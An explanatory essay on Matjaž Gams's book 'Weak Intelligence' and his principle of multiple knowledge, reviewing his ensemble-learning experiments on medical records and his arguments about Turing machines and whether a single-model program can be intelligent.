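# Matjaž Gams's "Weak Intelligence" and the Principle of Multiple Knowledge

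## The book, its author and its central claim

*Weak Intelligence: Through the Principle and Paradox of Multiple Knowledge* (2001) is a book by the Slovenian computer scientist Matjaž Gams about what a machine would need to think. Nova Science Publishers of Huntington, New York, published the 245-page book as volume 6 of the series *Advances in Computation: Theory and Practice*. Gams's central idea, the "multiple knowledge" of the subtitle, is that several different models of the same problem, working together, do better than any one of them. He also makes the much bolder claim that a system with only one model can never reach human-like intelligence. A model here means one body of knowledge and one procedure for applying it, such as a set of rules for diagnosing a disease or a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an answer). Gams also calls this a "knowledge base",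 "method" or "system".

Gams works at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, where he became head of the Department of Intelligent Systems in 2004. His doctorate, from the University of Ljubljana, was on using multiple models in machine learning. The Slovenian Academy of Engineering's biography, *Matjaž Gams*, dates it to 1989, while the reference list in Gams and Križman (1991), *The Principle of Multiple Knowledge*, gives 1987.

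The book has eleven chapters and does not introduce the principle until the sixth. The earlier chapters cover the history of AI, the growth of computing power, the brain and the debate between "strong" and "weak" AI, and they include a long chapter on Alan Turing, Gödel's theorem and the limits of formal systems. Chapter 7 collects confirmations of the principle from machine learning, simulated models and human reasoning. Chapter 8 contrasts the principle with Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The next chapter covers quantum computing and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and ends by returning to multiple knowledge. A chapter titled "Strong AI Fights Back" comes before the conclusion. No full text of the book turned up online, so this account relies on its table of contents, Gams's own summary and papers he published before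 and after the book.

### From a measurement to a principle

The idea began as a practical finding in the late 1980s, when Gams compared around twenty learning programs on two sets of medical records. In 1989 he reported that a combination of the two best programs nearly always performed best, though typically by only about one percentage point.

Two years later Gams and Križman gave the finding a name and a general form. They argued that expert systems, programs that apply rules elicited from human specialists, succeeded only where the application was small and well understood and the experts agreed with each other. Harder problems, they wrote, have no single compact body of knowledge to encode and no perfect algorithm for applying it. People cope by forming expert groups and cross-checking what they hear. AI researchers apparently did not do the same, since a keyword search of 50,000 abstracts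 from ten years of AI literature had found only a few on the subject. The keywords may have been too narrow, because the same paper lists four earlier projects that had combined decision trees or algorithms. Gams and Križman ended with the fairly modest recommendation that people use many knowledge bases for most difficult practical tasks, and did not claim that intelligence requires more than one.

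Gams took that step over the next few years. In *Real AI* (1993) he proposed that a program exhibits AI if it can change as a result of interactions with its environment, and added that no program yet counted as intelligent. *Strong vs. Weak AI* (1995) mostly surveys disputes in the field, but in one section, which a footnote identifies as his personal opinion and contribution, Gams adds a second and far stronger thesis about intelligence as such. He reused the material in a chapter of *Mind Versus Computer* (1997), a collection he edited with Marcin Paprzycki and Xindong Wu. The chapter's abstract, printed in the periodical *Mathesis Universalis* (1998), repeats the 1995 abstract almost word for word and adds that weak AI has better long-term prospects. The book was published in 2001.

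Gams has acknowledged a debt to Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) explained intelligence as the managed interaction of many diverse agents, none of them intelligent by itself. In his obituary *In memory of Marvin Minsky* (2016), Gams recalled Minsky's saying that you don't really understand a thing if you understand it in only one way, and wrote that this idea had influenced him to introduce the principle and the paradox. His account is plausible, but the acknowledgement came late: the 1991 paper does not cite Minsky, and the 1995 paper lists him among several researchers who had done related work. In a web summary of the book, also titled *Weak Intelligence*, Gams places Minsky among his opponents, who expect intelligence from faster computers, but later on the same page he cites Minsky's society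 of minds as support.

### The general thesis and the strong thesis

Gams uses the name "principle of multiple knowledge" for two claims together. The general thesis, in its 1995 wording, is that constructing and combining several models, each with its own viewpoint on the problem, will generally give better performance in real-life domains than relying on one, provided someone can design a reasonable combination. "Performance" means, for example, the percentage of tasks a system solves, and "reasonable" means, for example, that a human expert designed the combination. The usual term in machine learning is an ensemble, which is several trained models whose outputs a program combines into one answer.

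Gams and Križman emphasized the word "reasonable" in their definition and left the user to find a combination that suits the task. If a combination fails, a defender can therefore always reply that it was not a reasonable one. The thesis is testable only where someone fixes the method of combining beforehand.

The 1991 and 1995 statements of the principle also compare the combination with a single model without specifying which one. In *Alan Turing, Turing Machines and Stronger* (2013), where Gams cites the book and calls the general thesis the "weak version" of the principle, the combination has to outperform only the models it contains. This standard is easier to meet, because a committee of three mediocre diagnosticians might outperform each of its members and still do worse than a good doctor who isn't on it.

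The strong thesis, as Gams put it in 1995, is that multiple semantic models are "an integral and necessary part of intelligence in any machine or being". He did not think that having many models was enough to make a system intelligent, since other conditions apply too. But he thought this condition would save researchers a great deal of searching, because he estimated that over 99 percent of existing computer systems were based on a single model.

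The general thesis can be true even if the strong thesis is false. Suppose that on 95 out of 100 sets of hospital records, a combination of three models diagnoses 85 percent of patients correctly and the best single model 84 percent. The general thesis would hold, but this wouldn't show whether one model could be intelligent, since a system that comes second by a point may still be very capable. The general thesis is about typical results, so it allows exceptions, whereas one intelligent machine with a single model would refute the strong thesis, however many sets of records favoured combinations. Gams accepted this test in 1995, when he named such a machine as the simplest disproof of weak AI. The strong thesis could also be true and the general thesis false, since intelligence might require several models even if combining them didn't improve medical diagnosis.

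People who heard Gams present the principle at conferences did not always distinguish the general thesis from the strong one. A common reaction, he reports, was that everybody knows more heads know more and that this changes nothing. That is a fair response to the general thesis. His reply draws on the strong thesis and on further claims about computation that he attaches to it. He claims that humans are in principle stronger computing mechanisms than present computers, that each person is a society of minds rather than a single identity, and that textbooks need a new chapter on the limits of the standard model of a computer.

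### The paradox

Section 6.3 of the book covers the paradox of multiple knowledge. The nearest statement of it found in Gams's papers dates from 1995, and the book may put it differently. Gams wrote then that one can always transform a set of models into a single model with the same performance, with more or less effort, but that in general no learning process can construct such a single model without designing multiple models along the way. The IAS biography treats the principle and the paradox as one discovery and explains it differently, saying that interactions are stronger than algorithms or equations.

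The first half of the 1995 statement is easy to show. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be three models, each of which assigns a diagnosis to any patient x, and let g be the rule that combines their answers, for instance a majority vote. Then

H(x) = g(h₁(x), h₂(x), h₃(x))

is itself one function from patients to diagnoses, and it agrees with the trio on every patient. If the list of symptoms is finite, one could write H out as a single decision tree. It need not be an unwieldy one. In experiments that Gams and two colleagues published in 1993, merging the models after they were complete reduced complexity and raised accuracy.

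The second half is about how to find H. Each type of model fits the data in its own way, capturing some of the noise (the errors and accidents in the records) along with the real pattern. During construction it is hard to tell which structure will suit unseen cases, and different structures tend to suit different groups of cases. Once several models are finished, it is usually not too difficult to discard the unsuccessful parts of each. The good single model therefore exists, but finding it requires building several models first.

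This is not a contradiction, since a model can exist even if a program that learns from limited data cannot find it. But Gams claims more than he has shown. He presents the general thesis as implying that it is "practically impossible" to match the set with one model. That does not follow, because the thesis is only that combinations usually win.

The paradox is also awkward for the strong thesis. If some set of models were intelligent, the merged model H would give the same answers as the set to every question, and H is a single model. Either intelligence is then more than performance, or H still counts as multiple because of what went into it. Gams seems to have taken the latter view in 1995, when he ruled out only intelligent programs in the form of a single model "not consisting of multiple models". This saves the thesis but makes it harder to refute, because a critic must now show that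 an intelligent program contains only one model, and the paper offers no rule for counting them.

### Three meanings of "weak AI"

The "weak" in the title refers to weak AI, a position in a debate, not to feeble intelligence. The philosopher John Searle coined the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI". In *Can computers think*, he gave the name "strong AI" to the view that the brain is just a digital computer and the mind is its program. The University of St Andrews' *Strong AI and Weak AI* describes his weak AI as the view that computers are powerful tools for doing things that humans otherwise do and for studying minds. This view is compatible with believing that no program will ever understand anything.

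Gams kept the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" but redefined them. Strong AI is the view that purely algorithmic processes can produce intelligence regardless of technology or architecture. Supporters of weak AI deny this and try to improve on pure computation by borrowing from other sciences, including neuroscience and physics. Gams set aside two extreme positions, that thermostats have feelings and that only humans can have feelings because only humans have souls. Weak AI in this sense is quite ambitious, because its supporters expect machines to be intelligent if they are built differently.

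Many people now use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, a system that handles one kind of task, such as playing chess. This third meaning describes a type of product, rather than an opinion as the other two do. A chess program is narrow AI, but Gams did not consider it intelligent at all, even when it beat most humans.

Gams distinguishes three answers to the question of whether computers can ever become intelligent. Supporters of strong AI, among whom he names Hans Moravec and Minsky, say yes, and think faster computers will be enough. Supporters of weak AI, among whom he counts himself and the physicist Roger Penrose, say no, however fast computers become, unless people build them significantly differently. Mentalists, who take the mind to be beyond the reach of formal science or outside the material world, say never. The first two camps agree that machines in general can be intelligent, since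 they consider humans a kind of machine, but they disagree about whether more speed would make present computers intelligent.

### Turing machines and the dividing line

Speed matters to that dispute because of an old result about what computers have in common. In 1936, Alan Turing described a formal model of a computer, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of unlimited length, with one symbol in each cell, and a head that follows a program. The head reads the symbol beneath it, may write another in its place, and moves one cell left or right. A *universal* Turing machine can carry out the program of any other Turing machine. According to the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. The key requirement,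 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that following the procedure must take no insight or ingenuity.

Gams regarded the Church-Turing thesis as the foundation of strong AI. If thinking is a step-by-step procedure, an ordinary computer can do it, given fast hardware, enough memory and the right program. In 1995 he granted that his strong thesis conflicts with a direct reading of the Church-Turing thesis, and he suggested two ways to resolve the conflict. A program on a single Turing machine might be intelligent if it contained enough models, or intelligence might require a more powerful kind of machine with multiplicity built into the way it computes. He later leaned towards the second. In *Alan M. Turing, izumitelj univerzalnega stroja* (2012), a lecture in Slovene, he described two connected Turing machines that write into each other's programs,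 much as two people influence each other in conversation. He said his book was about whether such a pair is still a Turing machine or something more powerful. He was convinced that his thesis held, but conceded that nobody could yet prove it conclusively.

In the book and the papers around it, Gams compares the principle to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, which states that the uncertainty in a particle's position times the uncertainty in its momentum is never less than a fixed amount: Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2. The constant ħ is so small that the limit is decisive for an electron but negligible for a billiard ball. Gams was interested in Heisenberg's principle as a border. In 1995 he wrote that it divides the world of atomic particles from the world of large ones, and that he was attempting to define an analogy for AI, with single-model systems on one side of the line and intelligent ones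 on the other.

Gams draws an analogy with quantum mechanics but does not deduce either thesis from it. His principle has no counterpart to ħ that an engineer could use to calculate how many models, or how much communication between them, a system needs before it crosses over. Gams himself wrote that his principle was more like the computer scientist Peter Wegner's claim that interaction is stronger than algorithms.

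## Simulations and experiments comparing several models with one

The general thesis is much easier to test than the strong one because the test only requires counting correct answers. Gams began with models that contained no knowledge.

### The 1991 simulation

In the simulation that Gams and Križman published in 1991, each "method" was a random generator. For each of 10,000 tasks, which had no content, it produced an answer and a confidence factor between 0 and 1. The answer was right with a preset probability, nearly always 0.5, and by default each method was right or wrong independently of the others. Gams and Križman combined the answers in two ways. The "best-one" rule took the answer with the highest confidence factor. The "majority" rule added up the confidence factors for and against the correct answer, and the combination succeeded if the sum in favour was larger.

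The printed example uses the best-one rule and a weak link between confidence and correctness. In 10 percent of cases, the program set the confidence factor above 0.5 if the answer was right and below 0.5 if it was wrong. In the other 90 percent, the factor was random.

| Number of methods | Simulated accuracy (%) | Calculated accuracy (%) | Average confidence when the combination was right (%) |
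|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 91.1 |
| 30 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 96.8 |

Gams and Križman printed only simulated figures. The calculated column comes from a short derivation that is not in their paper. A right answer has a confidence factor above 0.5 with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55, and a wrong answer with probability 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. Right and wrong answers are equally common, so an answer with confidence above 0.5 is right 55 percent of the time and one with confidence below 0.5 is right 45 percent of the time. The highest of n confidence factors falls below 0.5 only if all n of them do, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Therefore

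accuracy(n) = 0.55 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 0.45 × 2⁻ⁿ = 0.55 − 0.10 × 2⁻ⁿ

The ceiling on accuracy is 55 percent. The simulated 55.7 percent for thirty methods is within the range of chance, since the standard error with 10,000 tasks is half a percentage point. The second method brings half of the possible gain, and each further method adds half as much as the one before. Confidence keeps rising because the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is on average about n/(n + 1). With thirty methods, the winning answer has a confidence factor of about 0.97 but is right 55 percent of the time.

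The ceiling comes from the best-one rule, not from combining methods in general. By a similar calculation, the majority rule with the same settings would reach about 59 percent with thirty methods and approach 100 percent with several thousand. This would require the methods' errors to be independent, which is not the case for programs that learn from the same patients.

Gams and Križman ran over 2,000 such tests with different settings and found three conditions for a significant gain: confidence must track accuracy, the other methods must not be much less accurate than the best one, and the methods must not be too similar. The gain was most noticeable with two to five methods. Confidence matters so much under the best-one rule because, according to the derivation, the ceiling is (1 + q)/2, where q is the share of cases in which confidence depends on correctness. When q is zero, the ceiling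 is 50 percent, however many methods there are.

They also argued that real systems should do better than the simulated ones, because they had mostly set the parameters lower than they expected in real life. This is reasonable for the link between confidence and accuracy. But their default of full independence is more favorable than real life, so the simulation shows what combining models can achieve when the required conditions hold, but not how often they do.

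### GINESYS and the medical records

The combined program in Gams's medical tests was GINESYS. In *Benchmarking Indicates Relevance of Multiple Knowledge* (1994), Gams writes that he built it out of frustration, because statistical programs kept scoring higher than AI programs in his first comparisons in 1987. He combined one program of each kind, on the hypothesis that the two ways of representing knowledge should be as different as possible.

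The AI half learns an ordered list of short if-then rules, and typically attaches about five confirming rules to each main rule. The statistical half is naive Bayes, a formula that starts from how common each diagnosis c is and multiplies by one factor for each recorded attribute Aᵢ of the patient, such as a symptom:

P(c | A) = P(c) × P(A₁ | c)/P(A₁) × P(A₂ | c)/P(A₂) × …

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats the attributes as independent. When the rules and naive Bayes give different diagnoses, GINESYS keeps the rules' diagnosis if the matching rules favour it clearly enough, and otherwise uses the one from naive Bayes. Gams expected short rules to work well on clear cases, and naive Bayes, which uses every attribute, to work better on difficult ones.

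The data came from patients of the Oncological Institute in Ljubljana. One set had 150 lymphography (lymphatic system imaging) cases in 9 diagnostic classes, and the other had 339 cases of primary tumour in 22 classes. In the standard test, each program learned from a random 70 percent of the cases and diagnosed the rest. Gams averaged the results of ten such runs.

| Program | Lymphography (% correct) | Primary tumour (% correct) |
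|---|---|---|
| GINESYS | 70.5 | 52.0 |
| Naive Bayes alone | 68.6 | 50.1 |
| Rules alone | 67.4 | 45.9 |
| ASSISTANT (a decision-tree program) | 62.1 | 47.9 |

By Gams and Križman's count, GINESYS had the best accuracy in all but 3 of 164 such averages. It usually led by one point, a small margin compared with the 10 to 15 points between the best system and a reasonably bad one. No single comparison was statistically significant by a t-test, because accuracy varied by around 5 points from run to run.

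In 1994 Gams counted 167 averages, again with 3 exceptions, and called the overall result highly significant. That claim is too strong, because he had made over 200 measurements and reached 167 by dropping those with more than 20 percent added noise or fewer than 70 training cases. Under the heaviest noise the rules alone did better than the combination, by 25.4 to 21.1 percent on lymphography with 50 percent noise. Leaving out such extreme conditions is defensible, but the count of three exceptions depends on it.

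The larger problem is that the 167 averages all reuse the same 489 patients, and many differ only in one setting of the same program, so they are not independent trials. A lymphography test had 45 patients, so a lead of one percentage point is less than half a patient per test. Repetition makes it more certain that GINESYS was slightly better on these records, but it adds very little evidence about other hospitals or other problems, and the thesis is about real-life tasks in general. However, other research groups also used the records, and Gams sent the program and the data to over 50 laboratories.

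In 1990 Gams heard of a single program that did better than GINESYS on both data sets, a version of naive Bayes by the computer scientist Bojan Cestnik. Naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, so if a symptom never occurs with some disease in the training data, one factor is zero and so is the whole product. Cestnik replaced such zeros with an estimate, and accuracy rose to 70.9 percent on lymphography and 54.1 percent on primary tumour. The gain on primary tumour was 4 points, about twice the gain from adding a second model.

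Gams added the improved naive Bayes classifier to GINESYS, but the combination did worse than the classifier alone. He then raised two thresholds so that the program relied on its rules less often, and the new version outperformed the classifier alone by 1.3 points on lymphography and 0.8 on primary tumour. The work took one day. A wide range of thresholds gave similar gains, so the result did not depend on a lucky setting, although he had chosen the new thresholds after the first attempt failed on the same data.

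The retuned version also gives some reason to doubt that the methods must be nearly equally good. Its rules alone classified only 36.3 percent of primary tumours correctly, compared with 54.1 percent for naive Bayes, but they still helped. A weak model can apparently be useful if the program follows it only where it is reliable. It therefore seems more important that a model's confidence match its accuracy than that the models have similar accuracy.

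### Results from other researchers

Other researchers also found that combining models helped. In *Knowledge Acquisition via Knowledge Integration* (1990), Brazdil and Torgo set out to build one knowledge base from several, such as the differing opinions of several experts or the output of several learning programs. Gams and Križman described the improvements as very significant. They also cited Buntine's *Learning Classification Rules Using Bayes* (1989) for a gain from combining decision trees that each began with a different question.

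Ali and Pazzani (1995), in *Error reduction through learning multiple descriptions*, ran their tests on 29 data sets, while most earlier experiments had used two or three. They had one rule-learning program produce several sets of rules, either by making some of its choices at random or by leaving out a different part of the training data each time. They credited Gams with being the first to use the latter method, but noted that he had merged his ten models into one and so lost the advantage of weighing evidence from different models.

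The gains varied widely between data sets. On a wine data set, eleven sets of rules with equal votes made one seventh as many errors as a single set. On primary tumour, which Gams had also used, the eleven sets made as many errors as one. Ali and Pazzani's explanation was that the gain shrank the more often the models made the same errors. They also found that combining models helped more where the data contained irrelevant attributes, and less where many of the training cases were labelled with the wrong class.

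This agrees well with the 1991 condition that methods must not be too similar. It does not contradict the GINESYS result, because Ali and Pazzani combined variants of one program while Gams combined two quite different ones. The primary tumour data are also unusually hard to classify. By Gams's count, 75 of the 339 patients have a counterpart with identical recorded attributes and a different diagnosis, and no number of models can distinguish the two from those attributes. The results on the 29 data sets do show that adding models is not enough by itself.

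### Winston's arch

Gams and Križman also tried an example with no noise in it, to see whether several solutions would be useful there. In the 1970s Patrick Winston had written a program that learned what an arch is from four arrangements of blocks. Two were arches and two were "near misses", which differ from an arch in some crucial way. Call the block on top A and the two pillars B and C. Winston's program concluded, in effect, that in an arch

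- B supports A,
- C supports A, and
- B and C do not touch.

FOIL, a later and more general program by Ross Quinlan, found a shorter rule from the same four examples: B supports A, and B and C do not touch. This rule fits all four, but it would also accept a block that rests on only one pillar. When Gams and Križman gave the problem to GINESYS, it found a second rule that fits the examples equally well: *C* supports A, and B and C do not touch. FOIL had printed only the first rule, so its user could not have known about the second.

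Seeing both rules is informative because their symmetry suggests that something is missing. Requiring both to hold gives exactly Winston's definition. Accepting a structure when *either* rule holds would be worse than using one rule alone, so here too the result depends on how the rules are combined.

GINESYS included Winston's definition among its rules, but tens of other rules had similar scores, so the example does not show that it learned the concept better. Two ordinary single-model programs produced the definition people expect only after two more near misses eliminated both of the short rules. Quinlan had already remarked that FOIL would need descriptions of many more objects. The arch is therefore weak evidence for the general thesis, which is about performance. It better supports showing users every solution that fits equally well.

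### How good must the combining rule be?

Gams wrote in 1995 that, according to formal models of the average case, combining needs a success rate of only around 0.6, a little better than chance, to bring an improvement. He cited work with Karba and Drobnič for this result and did not repeat the derivation. The following reconstruction for two programs shows where such a number can come from.

Suppose that out of 100 patients both programs are right about 60, only the first is right about 12, and only the second about 8. The better program alone gets 72. A combining rule makes a difference only on the 20 patients where exactly one program is right, and it has to choose correctly on more than 12 of them to beat the better program, which is 60 percent. In general, if a is the number of cases where only the better program is right and b the number where only the other one is, the success rate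 s has to satisfy

s > a / (a + b)

For two equally good programs the threshold is 50 percent, and any rule better than a coin toss will work. If the second program were right on only 2 of the 20 patients, the threshold would be 90 percent. So 0.6 is enough when the programs are close in quality and fail on different cases, as in the simulation, but not for every pair of programs.

For the worst case, Gams relied on Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991). He read their analysis as showing that a combined system does at least as well as the best single one, but they proved a weaker result. In their algorithm, N programs each start with a weight of 1, and the combination outputs whichever of two possible answers has the greater total weight. Whenever the combination is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the programs that were wrong by a fixed factor below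 1, such as one half.

With a factor of one half the proof is short. Each time the combination errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total shrinks to three quarters or less. After M errors it is at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. If the best program has made m errors, its own weight is still at least (1/2)ᵐ, and this cannot exceed the total. Solving for M gives

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

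If the best of ten programs makes 20 mistakes, the combination is certain to make no more than 56. This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, without assuming independence, and is useful to someone who does not know in advance which program is best. However, it allows the combination to make more mistakes than the best program. Littlestone and Warmuth's randomized version can bring the long-run error rate as close as one likes to that of the best program, but this is still not an improvement on it.

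Another of their variants fits Gams's idea better. It never lets a weight fall below a floor, so a program that did badly early can regain influence. If one program is good on the first stretch of cases and another on the second, the bound depends on the errors of the best program in each stretch. The combination can then do better over the whole sequence than any of its members.

### Is the thesis true by definition?

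The history of GINESYS shows how easily a failed combination can be excluded from the general thesis as not "reasonable". When the first attempt to include the improved naive Bayes failed, Gams adjusted the thresholds until the combination won. Some setting was bound to do at least as well as naive Bayes, because GINESYS is identical to naive Bayes when the threshold is so high that the rules never prevail. The claim that some combination matches the best model is therefore trivial. A substantive claim would be that people can usually find a combination that does strictly better, without looking at the test cases first.

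Gams met this standard in part. He took GINESYS's default functions for judging rules from the literature before running the tests, and the original version still performed better. Tests could have refuted the thesis in this form, and in Ali and Pazzani's primary tumour test a simple vote brought no improvement.

The lack of a rule for counting models is a more serious difficulty, both for this thesis and for the strong one. In 1994 Gams argued that naive Bayes is itself multiple, since the factors for each attribute can be treated as a small knowledge base. In the improved version, these small knowledge bases disagreed with the final diagnosis in 46 percent of lymphography tests and 66 percent of primary tumour tests. Comparing GINESYS with its two halves makes clear what a single model is, but this is no longer clear if each attribute inside naive Bayes also counts as a model. The one program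 that had beaten GINESYS would then count as a success for multiple knowledge too, as would nearly any program that uses more than one symptom.

### Occam's razor and Bayesian averaging

Gams thought that the principle clashed with at least the simplified forms of Occam's razor. In 1995 he wrote that the razor can mislead people who apply it blindly, and that an upgraded version might hold for sets of models.

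In his own measurements, Occam's razor and the thesis conflict less. On primary tumour, ASSISTANT got 47.9 percent right with a pruned decision tree and 41.3 percent with an unpruned one about four times the size. The main rules in GINESYS were short, averaging 1.4 attributes on lymphography and 2.3 on primary tumour. Simplicity helped within each model, and adding a second simple model helped a little more. The razor conflicts with the thesis only if one reads it as a rule to keep a single hypothesis and discard the rest.

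A preference for simple models also suits some domains better than others. In *Learning Classification Trees*, Buntine (1991) treated this preference as a choice of prior, the probability assigned to each tree before seeing the data. He thought a universal prior made no sense. In his view, a strong preference for small trees was reasonable for medical records, where many attributes may be noise, while larger trees were reasonable where every attribute is informative.

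Bayesian classification is closer still to the general thesis, because in its full form it already combines hypotheses. The probability that a new case x belongs to class c, given the training data D, is

P(c | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(c | x, T)

where the sum runs over all possible trees T and each tree counts in proportion to how probable the data make it. Buntine also tried keeping only the most probable tree. The results were somewhat disappointing, sometimes better and sometimes worse than those of established programs, and too sensitive to the choice of prior. The full Bayesian method, which includes averaging, was consistently as good as the other programs or better, though it took more computation. Since nobody can sum over every tree, Kwok and Carter (1990), in *Multiple decision trees*, averaged a few highly probable ones, as Buntine had proposed in 1987.

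Gams and Križman suggested that one could modify the Bayesian procedure to capture their principle. The full procedure hardly needs modifying, and Ali and Pazzani named Bayesian theory as the main theoretical basis for learning several models. This supports the general thesis but makes it less original.

Bayesian averaging still differs from Gams's principle in its reason for combining models. It deals with uncertainty about which tree is right, and as data accumulate, the weight normally concentrates on one tree or on several that make the same predictions. Gams believed that different models suit different groups of cases, which would still be true with unlimited data. His measurements slightly support this view. On primary tumour, the lead of GINESYS over naive Bayes grew from 0.1 points when the programs learned from 20 percent of the cases to 2.0 points when they learned from 80 percent.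 But the rules alone also improved over that range, from 26.9 to 46.7 percent, so the lead may have grown simply because naive Bayes was combined with better rules. Even the largest training set had only about 270 patients, too few to tell whether the lead would last with more data.

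## Arguments that a single program cannot be intelligent

A lead of a point or two on medical records is little evidence about whether a system with one model could be intelligent. Gams's case for the strong thesis is mostly theoretical, and its strength depends on which of two versions is meant. Gams left both open in 1995. On the *architectural* version, an ordinary computer can be intelligent, but only if its program contains many models. On the *computational* version, no ordinary computer can be intelligent, because intelligence requires a machine more powerful than a Turing machine.

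The architectural reading is about how to write programs, and it is compatible with the Church-Turing thesis. The computational reading is a much stronger claim, because it can be true only if the Church-Turing thesis is false or human thought is not a step-by-step procedure.

### Sloman's scale

A scale that Gams borrowed from the AI researcher Aaron Sloman helps to place the two readings. Sloman (1992), in *The emperor's real mind*, a review of a book by Penrose, distinguished eight versions of the strong AI thesis. They all start from an undiscovered algorithm of intelligence and differ in what else a system needs. In Gams's summary, the main steps run from the strongest version of strong AI to the weakest:

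| Version | What intelligence requires besides the right algorithm |
|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing |
| T1a | The steps of the algorithm must take place in time |
| T2 | The program must reliably control the process |
| T3 | Several processes must run together, but they may share one processor |
| T4 | The processes must run on physically separate processors |
| T5 | Some part must have powers beyond digital computing, perhaps from chemistry or biology |

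If T1 were true, a book that recorded everything in Einstein's brain could think. T1a excludes the book, but not loose pages that happen to form a new story when someone throws them into the air. T2 excludes such accidents. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Sloman thought T2 excluded this case too, because the link between the rulebook and the man is too loose.

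The architectural reading belongs at T3 because it allows all the models to share one processor. The computational reading is close to T5, but Gams expected the extra power to come from how thinking processes interact, not from any special property of brain tissue.

Gams also gave two engineering reasons for going as far as T4, although he granted that one Turing machine has the same computational power as many in parallel. If one processor simulates several others and fails, they all stop, whereas a group of real processors can often lose one and carry on. The single processor must also keep checking on each simulated process, so it cannot respond to events as they happen. These are good reasons to put several processors in a robot, but they don't show that a robot with one fast and reliable processor would be unintelligent.

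The architectural reading has better support in Sloman's premise that what makes something intelligent is how it does things, not what it does. Sloman (1996), in *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, added that Turing-machine computation is too general a notion to explain minds, because many computations involve nothing mental. This premise would defend the strong thesis against the paradox of multiple knowledge, because a merged model could give the same answers as a set of models and still lack intelligence, since it arrives at them differently. But Gams could then not cite the accuracy of GINESYS as support, because he had measured only its answers. The premise also doesn't show that the right architecture contains several models.

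The lack of a rule for counting models is a problem here too. A programmer may write a hundred interacting agents, which a compiler translates into one long list of machine instructions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* that, by the Church-Turing thesis, such a translation is always possible. The agents and the list are the same program at two levels of description, so a defender of the architectural reading has to say which level to count at.

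### Can one machine simulate several?

Some people who heard Gams at conferences objected that the principle contradicts the Church-Turing thesis, because a Turing machine with several tapes is equivalent to a machine with one. For example, a one-tape machine can simulate a two-tape machine by keeping the contents of the first tape in its odd-numbered cells and those of the second in its even-numbered cells, and moving back and forth between them. This takes longer but gives the same result.

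Gams replied that the essential difference is that multiple *programs* interact. He added that an open environment, which nobody can formalize, makes it possible to solve tasks better in principle than a Turing machine can.

Interaction between programs is not enough to answer the objection. A universal Turing machine stores programs as text on its tape, so it can alternate between steps of program A and steps of program B, even if the two send each other messages or alter each other's instructions. Gams's reply therefore depends entirely on the open environment, and he relied on Wegner for that part of the argument.

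### Wegner's claim and its critics

Wegner argued in 1997 that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. A Turing machine has all its input on the tape when it starts and takes no more until it finishes. Nobody can drive home from work that way, because the right move depends on what other drivers do in the meantime. Wegner's "interaction machine" is a Turing machine that can also exchange input and output with its surroundings while it runs. He held that no Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of an interaction machine, because however much input is on the tape beforehand, the outside world can always add more.

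By Wegner's account, even a machine that only repeats its input behaves more richly than a Turing machine. He gave the example of a person who knows nothing about chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves onto the other's board, and so can win half the games. The skill belongs to the masters. The example is also awkward for Gams, because the copying machine has a single, trivial program. If interaction gives it extra power, it does so without multiple models. Wegner also regarded parallel and distributed computing as algorithmic as long as they receive no outside input.

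Prasse and Rittgen (1998) replied in *Why Church's thesis still holds* that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. The classical notion concerns functions, where a finite input determines an output, and driving home is not such a function. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Feedback on Wegner Paper* credit Wegner with a good idea but object that he neither defined interactive systems formally nor proved that they can do more than algorithms.

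Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, answered Wegner and Eberbach's later version of the claim with a thought experiment. Someone teaches a computer by typing to it on a teletype, which records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, an identical computer with the same starting program reads the tape. It passes through the same states and produces the same outputs, so the difference between live input and taped input is essentially trivial.

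A defender of Wegner could object that the tape exists only afterwards, while the first computer had to respond before anyone knew the next keystroke. Cockshott and Michaelson's second argument covers this case. They start with an ordinary Turing machine that reads its input from one tape, writes its output on another and works on a third. Wherever its program would halt, they make it return to its starting state instead, keeping what is on the working tape. It can then respond to one input, read the next, and use what it stored earlier. The modified machine never halts, but it is still a Turing machine, and it behaves like Wegner and Eberbach's standard example of an interaction machine.

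Turing apparently saw no need for a new kind of machine either. Cockshott and Michaelson point out that the computer in his 1950 test of machine intelligence converses with a person by typing, and that he described it as an ordinary digital computer. Gams read Turing's 1950 article differently. In *Alan M. Turing, izumitelj univerzalnega stroja* he quoted Turing's remark that intelligent behaviour presumably departs from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of computation, and took it to mean that a formal system alone is too weak for intelligence. But Turing went on to call the departure "a rather slight one", which hardly suggests a machine with new powers.

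Cockshott and Michaelson did agree with part of Wegner's position. In algorithmic information theory, the information in a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a computer has a blank disk, a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits (64 kilobytes) and no input. However long it runs, the information on the disk and in its output together cannot exceed about 2¹⁹ bits. This limit disappears once the computer can read from a keyboard or a network. A machine that learns from the world can therefore hold information it could not have generated alone. This is a good reason to give an intelligent machine senses, but a single program can use them as well as two programs can.

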